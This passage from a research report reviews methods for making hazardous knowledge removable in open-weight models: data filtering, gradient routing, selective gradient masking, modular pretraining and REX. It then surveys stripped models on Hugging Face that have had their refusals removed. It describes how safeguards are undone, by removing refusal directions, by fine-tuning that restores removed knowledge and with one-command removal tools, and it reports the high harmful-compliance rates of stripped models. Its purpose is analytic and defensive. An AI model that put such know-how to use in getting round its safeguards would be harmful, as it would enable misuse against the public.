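Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its test, a model has three attempts to take control of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about 83% of the improvement from further training (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points).

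Moonshot's filtering was a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance* because it covered only the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the beginning might have done more. But most of the improvement evidently came from getting better at programming in general, which a developer can't remove and still have a coding model to sell. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss-120b, in which specialist training on hacking added little, support this explanation.

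The comparison measures skill, not tamper resistance, but tamper resistance would protect little here because fully reversing Moonshot's cuts would only raise the score from 81.0% to 90.5%.

Moonshot defends the cuts by arguing that an open model should not extend what anyone can do with AI in hacking. The company says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The weights were public by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Users who want a model that is better at hacking do not need to tamper with those weights, because they can use DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test.

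## Making the hazardous knowledge the removable part

Data filtering protects a model only to the extent that the filter catches the hazardous documents. It also leaves the developer without a version that knows the subject, which a vetted laboratory might want. Alternatively, the developer can train on all the data, concentrate the hazardous knowledge in known parameters, and delete those parameters before publishing the weights.

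A recipient can make a model more dangerous by leaving out its safety adapter. If the hazardous knowledge is the removable part, the developer deletes it before release. The recipient then has nothing to switch off and would have to teach the model the subject again. How hard that is depends on how much of the knowledge was in the deleted part.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its current form. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing masks the gradients so that chosen text changes only a chosen region of the network, although the whole network still contributes to predicting that text.

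To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch. When the model trains on selected words in the unwanted text, they slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons learn the material instead. They then delete the new neurons and briefly train the model on ordinary text to repair the damage this causes.

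The first test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and aimed to remove what the model had learned from stories that mentioned trees or forests. The test compared gradient routing with filtering the training data and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering best withstood retraining on 64 of those stories, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for its damage to general performance. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat both. However, the model got worse at the other stories as more data was routed.

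The larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on hazardous biology and by 1.939 on general text, so at first it did more damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. After both steps, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.032 above on general text.

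Because loss is a negative logarithm, these figures mean that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about 17% on hazardous biology and 3% on general text. The removal was selective but modest, and it wasn't limited to the routed words, since loss on hazardous biology still rose by 0.171 without them. But an attack with two examples is very weak, and this test had no filtered model for comparison.

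### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to disturb the rest of the training less and let less hazardous material into the parameters that stay. Their version, selective gradient masking, sets aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as removable and treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the removable parameters change.
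- On text that is confidently harmless, the removable parameters count as zero, so the others learn to work without them.
- On text without a clear label, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

The third rule lets unlabelled hazardous text change any parameter, but most of its effect can still end up in the removable ones. Suppose a model's knowledge of a hazardous fact is a + b, where b is removable. The right value is 1, and the error is ½(a + b − 1)². Labelled examples have raised b to 0.8 while the mask kept a at 0. An unlabelled example then produces a slope of −0.2, so a training step of size 0.5 raises a by 0.1. A filtered model has no b and has learned nothing from labelled examples, so the same unlabelled example produces a slope of −1 and raises a by 0.5. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

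Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters meant to hold Spanish, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining parameters. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. By the same definition, a filtered model leaks 100%.

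These figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere but not in the leakage measurements. They also chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of documents, such as an article that includes a laboratory method but is mainly about something else.

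Their second test used real labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained a 254-million-parameter model to keep biology in one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer, and compared it with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less training an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same performance, so a high figure means a large loss. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning, half of it on biology, restored the unfiltered model's performance on biology:

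| Method | Loss in biology | Loss in related sciences | Loss in general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained on the remaining articles with the same amount of computing. Gradient masking reduced general knowledge somewhat but preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter did. RMU, applied to the unfiltered model, lasted only 50 steps.

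After gradient masking, relearning took 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the whole training collection. An attacker would therefore have to repeat much of the original education, although this would cost little at this size. Shilov and colleagues checked whether the model relearned slowly only because it was generally weaker. They compared it with filtered models that had equally poor general knowledge, and it took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. It regained some biology faster at first, so part of the removal was probably superficial.

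The results also give some evidence against the objection that related knowledge makes the missing subject easy to relearn. The strict filter removed medicine and chemistry as well, but this delayed the recovery of biology by only 25 steps. However, a small model may be poor at using chemistry to learn biology, and a larger one could benefit more. The tests also started from the weights as trained, without the rescaling that sped up relearning in one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

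### Testing the idea at larger sizes

Shilov and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and their models, with 64 and 254 million parameters, are tiny by current standards. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's modules but only sometimes trains the rest of the network.

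Researchers isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in removable modules of an 800-million-parameter model. With accurate labels, deleting the modules removed these subjects about as well as filtering the training data did. With half the labels missing, the model performed as well on the deleted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists tolerance of bad labels among its reasons for preferring this approach, along with the option of giving different users different capabilities. A developer who has accurate labels and wants only a public version has less reason to prefer it.

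Roland and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data and put each sensitive subject into a LoRA adapter. Leaving out the adapters worked about as well as deleting the modules when the labels were accurate, but no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. LoRA, which makes a safety measure easy to discard, can therefore also keep hazardous knowledge out of a release, provided that the base model never learned it.

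Removal was more effective in larger models, which fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology and regained less of that ability after fine-tuning. However, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The comparison with an ordinary model shows that the method works, but the danger depends on what the released model can do. Each of the two largest sizes also had only one training run.

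Their attack was also small. They fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The method withstood this attack about as well as filtering did, and much better than MaxEnt, an unlearning method that lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

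### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods require training a model from scratch. REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. The paper tests it on Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (26 billion) and Intern-S2, which has the same number of layers and experts as the Qwen model.

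REX first counts how often the model uses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates the eight copies and general text updates the original experts. The router, which chooses experts for each token, learns to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU to clean up what remains.

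The cleanup does much of the work. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copied experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Copied experts deleted, then RMU, then harmless fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
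| RMU on the original, then harmless fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts alone left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. The deletion was still selective, since removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. When Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back into the cleaned Qwen model, its score returned to 80.8%. The copied experts evidently held enough knowledge to answer the questions, but the rest of the model held much of it too. The gradient mask stops new hazardous knowledge from entering the original experts but does not erase what they already contain. Training from scratch avoids this problem.

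Harmless fine-tuning then undid the cleanup in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, bringing accuracy back almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. It seems to have reversed the drop in accuracy from RMU but not the drop from deleting experts. Gemma 4 kept more of the cleanup.

Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result, in which Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8% after the same fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model with the copied experts attached, so that those experts absorbed the relevant updates, and then deleted the experts. This is useful to a developer who wants to finish training before release. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the 63.0% result is a better guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it.

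Even the 63.0% came from fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions with the life sciences removed. An attacker would use biology papers, and Jin and colleagues did not test how quickly those would restore the rest. They also compared REX with nine unlearning methods but not with a filtered model, and did not vary the accuracy of the labels. There is therefore less evidence that such experts make hazardous knowledge durably removable than there is for gradient masking from the start of training.

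The developer must also keep the original model and the deleted experts private. If someone leaked the experts, others could reattach them without retraining the model.

### Knowledge that does not come apart

Removing a dangerous subject from a model usually also damages its knowledge of related subjects. After REX removed biosecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The overall drop from 82.4% to 77.2% looks acceptable, but the larger loss in biology and health would probably make the model a poor choice for a medical school.

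Separating the unwanted knowledge from the rest more cleanly during training might reduce the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used selective gradient masking for different shares of the training steps to produce models in which the two were mixed to different degrees. Unlearning did more collateral damage in models where they were more entangled. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing can make the trade-off more efficient, but accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same computation.

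Skills can be even harder to separate than facts, at least in a finished model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B without harming Python or Bash, another scripting language. When they edited every layer with RMU, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which made it hard to stop at the right point. Three of five further runs with an automatic stopping rule damaged Bash too much before they had removed enough Perl. When Bash was added to the material that training was meant to preserve, all five new runs failed in the same way.

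Editing a single layer did less damage. All five runs removed enough Perl without harming the other skills too much, but each model regained at least half of its lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples. Proud and Fram also found that models could still recognise facts that seemed to have been removed. After their deepest RMU edits, models did poorly at ranking possible completions of a geography fact, but picked the right answer every time when each candidate was presented as a yes-or-no question.

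Their experiments did not include training that localises a capability from the start. Roland and colleagues built a Lisp module that suggests such training can separate programming languages better, but they measured how well the model predicted text, not whether its programs worked. Hacking is also harder to separate than Lisp, and a removable module for security material would probably leave behind much the same skill as Moonshot's cuts did in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

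### Requests that need no special knowledge

Someone can still paste a hazardous document into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

Many harmful requests don't require specialized hazardous knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter, a racist pamphlet or a message to scam a pensioner with the same knowledge of language it uses for harmless letters. A developer cannot move that knowledge into a module and delete it without ruining the model, so protection against these requests still depends on the model refusing them.

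It is unclear how well refusal training and removable knowledge work together. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction-following training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Deleting a virology module would not protect a model's refusals to help with threats and fraud, which a short fine-tuning run can still remove.

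## What happens to models after release

Evidence from released models is messier than experimental results, but it shows what people have actually done to safeguards rather than what they could do.

### Stable Diffusion's two approaches

Stability AI tried both a detachable filter and filtered training data within months of releasing the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Early versions came with a safety checker, a separate classifier that blanked out any finished picture that looked sexual, but users could switch it off. For version 2, released that November, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. Users complained, and a few weeks later the company loosened that filter in version 2.1. Users who disliked the data filtering could also keep using version 1.

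Casper and colleagues list version 1, but not version 2, among the image and video models that researchers have identified as common tools for deepfakes. This is weak evidence that missing training images are a more lasting obstacle than a checker that users can turn off. Version 1 was released first, and people may have preferred it for reasons unrelated to sexual content. The list also includes FLUX and Wan2.x, whose developers report choosing their training data partly for safety. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would need to compare versions that were otherwise equally good and popular.

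Image models also show how hard it is to withdraw a file that people want to keep. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models of real people after payment processors pressured it. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

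*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a community on the message board 4chan that makes fake nude images. Of the models its members shared, 98.7% came through one public archive. Of the models in that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original website at least once but were still available to download. This community could therefore easily get around takedowns, but the 63.0% figure does not estimate how often takedowns fail in general, because the archive exists to preserve deleted models.

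### Counting stripped language models

A stripped model is one that someone has republished after deliberately removing its refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026.

Other surveys have reached quite different totals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for dozens of keywords in several languages and used a language model to sort the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from known examples and traced which models and datasets others had built on them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched by keyword only.

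| Survey | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain labels | Over 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | Models without effective safeguards | 11,598 |
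| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | Models matching keywords | 8,608 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. About three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies. Their total also includes models that never had safety training to remove, such as Zephyr-7B and the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. The keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* include "roleplay", which could match models that still refuse harmful requests. Searching by label can also miss stripped models, because uploaders don't have to label their models accurately.

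Even the larger totals are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. The originals, copies and merged models in the 10a Labs survey, which ended a few days later, come to just under 0.5% of that number. Their share of chat models must be higher, since the site also hosts models for speech, images and other purposes.

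The number of abliterated models is growing faster than Hugging Face as a whole. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Hugging Face grew roughly fourfold between June 2024 and February 2026.

Automation explains much of the recent increase. According to 10a Labs, removing refusal took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a new tool reduced the job to a single command. New stripped originals rose from an average of about 89 a month before the tool to about 338 a month afterwards, and the number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

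### Whether the labels are accurate

Stripped models usually comply with many more harmful requests. Lin and colleagues put 55 requests to 84 randomly chosen models from their collection, which answered 69.3% without a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for models with safeguards. Checking for refusal phrases is a crude measure, but GPT-4o also rated the answers as more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.24, compared with 1.94 for models with safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, and unmodified ones with 19.2%.

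Lin and colleagues also compared models with the ones they came from. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each group answered without a refusal phrase:

| How the new model was made | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Removing a refusal direction | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

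The first two rows confirm that the methods from the experiments also work when hobbyists use them, though many of the resulting models still refuse some requests. The last row matters for distribution because a stripped model can be compressed enough to run on an ordinary laptop and stay almost as compliant. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, so an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight needs only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

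### Hosting rules and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for those purposes. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. It left up other models from the same uploader, and models from other people that were also advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

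Hugging Face relies partly on its users to report problems. Lin and colleagues write that it acts only after such reports, and that it had flagged 16.52% of the models in their collection as violating its policy. They base that figure on a "Not For All Audiences" tag. However, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the tag can be added to a model's description so that people do not come across violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. A tagged model has not necessarily broken any rule, so the percentage is a poor measure of enforcement.

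Other hosts also have difficulty telling research from misuse. GitHub, a website for sharing software, allows code that people can use for both attack and defence, including malware for research, and assumes good intentions. It may restrict access in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

Taking down an original stripped model leaves its copies online. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, usually from different accounts. One account with 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of the same models remained. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their collection had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

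Copying stripped models is much more concentrated than stripping them. In the 10a Labs survey, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of those who stripped models published only one. A host could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few large copiers than by pursuing a thousand small producers. But only 6% of one of the three accounts' output is stripped models, so closing that account would also remove many harmless models.

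Takedowns may still discourage casual users, even if they can't make a model disappear. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering stripped models to everyone. The 10a Labs survey gives some support to this distinction. New applications built on stripped models began to increase quickly in mid-2025, before the automated removal tool appeared but at the same time as improvements to a service that lets people install a model with one command. If convenience contributed to the increase, making stripped models harder to find and install should reduce their use somewhat.

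### What developers disclose

Most developers of open-weight models do not report how well their safeguards resist removal. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for the most popular model or model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a foundation model that year. These models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Six of the ten documents mentioned choosing training data for safety, in anything from a sentence or two to a full section. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only gpt-oss came with a tampering test, OpenAI's study of worst-case fine-tuning.

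A developer whose technical report mentions no testing may still have done some, but outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, and a company with good results would have an obvious reason to report them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia released separate guard models, but users can leave these out.

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI call tests of a model's most dangerous abilities after harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want developers to consider other ways of altering a model, including pruning, merging and changes to its activations. They recommend that developers who substantially change the training data or methods repeat the affected tests instead of relying on old results.

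Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the framework's example of a careful release. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of these evaluations does not mention a tampering test. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. According to Stokel-Walker, the model complied with every harmful request in separate tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

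Staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but it could not stop people from removing the model's refusals once the weights were public. A version marketed for offensive hacking was on Hugging Face by early October.

Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3.1 Pro than most developers do about their models, including the effect of its data cuts. By 11 November, within days of the weights' release, someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face.

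### Why people remove refusals

Refusal training sometimes makes models reject legitimate questions, and some people just want a model that answers them. A security professional may need working attack code to test a company's defences, and a nurse may ask about dangerous doses. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models made for work such as programming, medical advice and offensive security, where ordinary models are especially likely to refuse. Their paper lists all these purposes under "malicious functionalities", which is too broad, since a medical model that answers questions about anatomy may be doing what a doctor needs.

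NPR also reports that stripped models can help investigators catch criminals and that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a removal tool told NPR that a handful of large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. Making refusals more accurate would not fully answer this objection, because it applies even when a refusal works as intended. Arditi, who helped discover refusal directions, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about stripped models.

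Sexual role-play and stories seem to account for much of the demand. Of the models Lin and colleagues collected, 3,446 had descriptions mentioning sexual role-play or similar content. Sexual fiction involving only adults may break a company's rules without hurting anyone, but the researchers also found models and services that generated sexual content about children. A count of stripped models includes both uses without distinguishing them.

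### From availability to harm

Applications built on stripped models show more about how people use them than the models themselves do. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended stripped models. General chatbots made up 37% of these projects, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Companies also sell access to stripped models.

10a Labs classified 411 of the GitHub projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It used a language model and did not check the results against human judgements, so the figure is only a rough guide. The category includes tools for hacking and fraud, but also content that merely exploits the absence of safeguards. Most of the GitHub projects probably have few users. All of them together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each.

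Download figures are an even weaker measure of harm. As *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains, Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. One person may download the same file every day onto a new cloud computer, while people who get a copy elsewhere are not counted. The totals also depend on which models researchers include. In the collection by Lin and colleagues, ten models account for almost half of about 179 million downloads, and most of those ten are original releases, not stripped versions.

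NPR reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used a stripped model to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing safeguards to someone planning scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums related to models without safeguards. These cases are good evidence that criminals and extremists are interested in such models, but they do not establish that a stripped model made an attack possible or that the person using it could not have found the same help elsewhere.

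To measure the harm caused by removing a model's safeguards, researchers would need to know what the same people would have done without the stripped model. Some would have given up, while others would have used a search engine or tricked a commercial chatbot into helping. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with guardrails in place. The developers of those chatbots can search their records for such conversations, but when someone runs a stripped model on a private computer, usually nobody else has a record of it. A small number of known cases could therefore mean that misuse is rare or that it mostly goes unnoticed.
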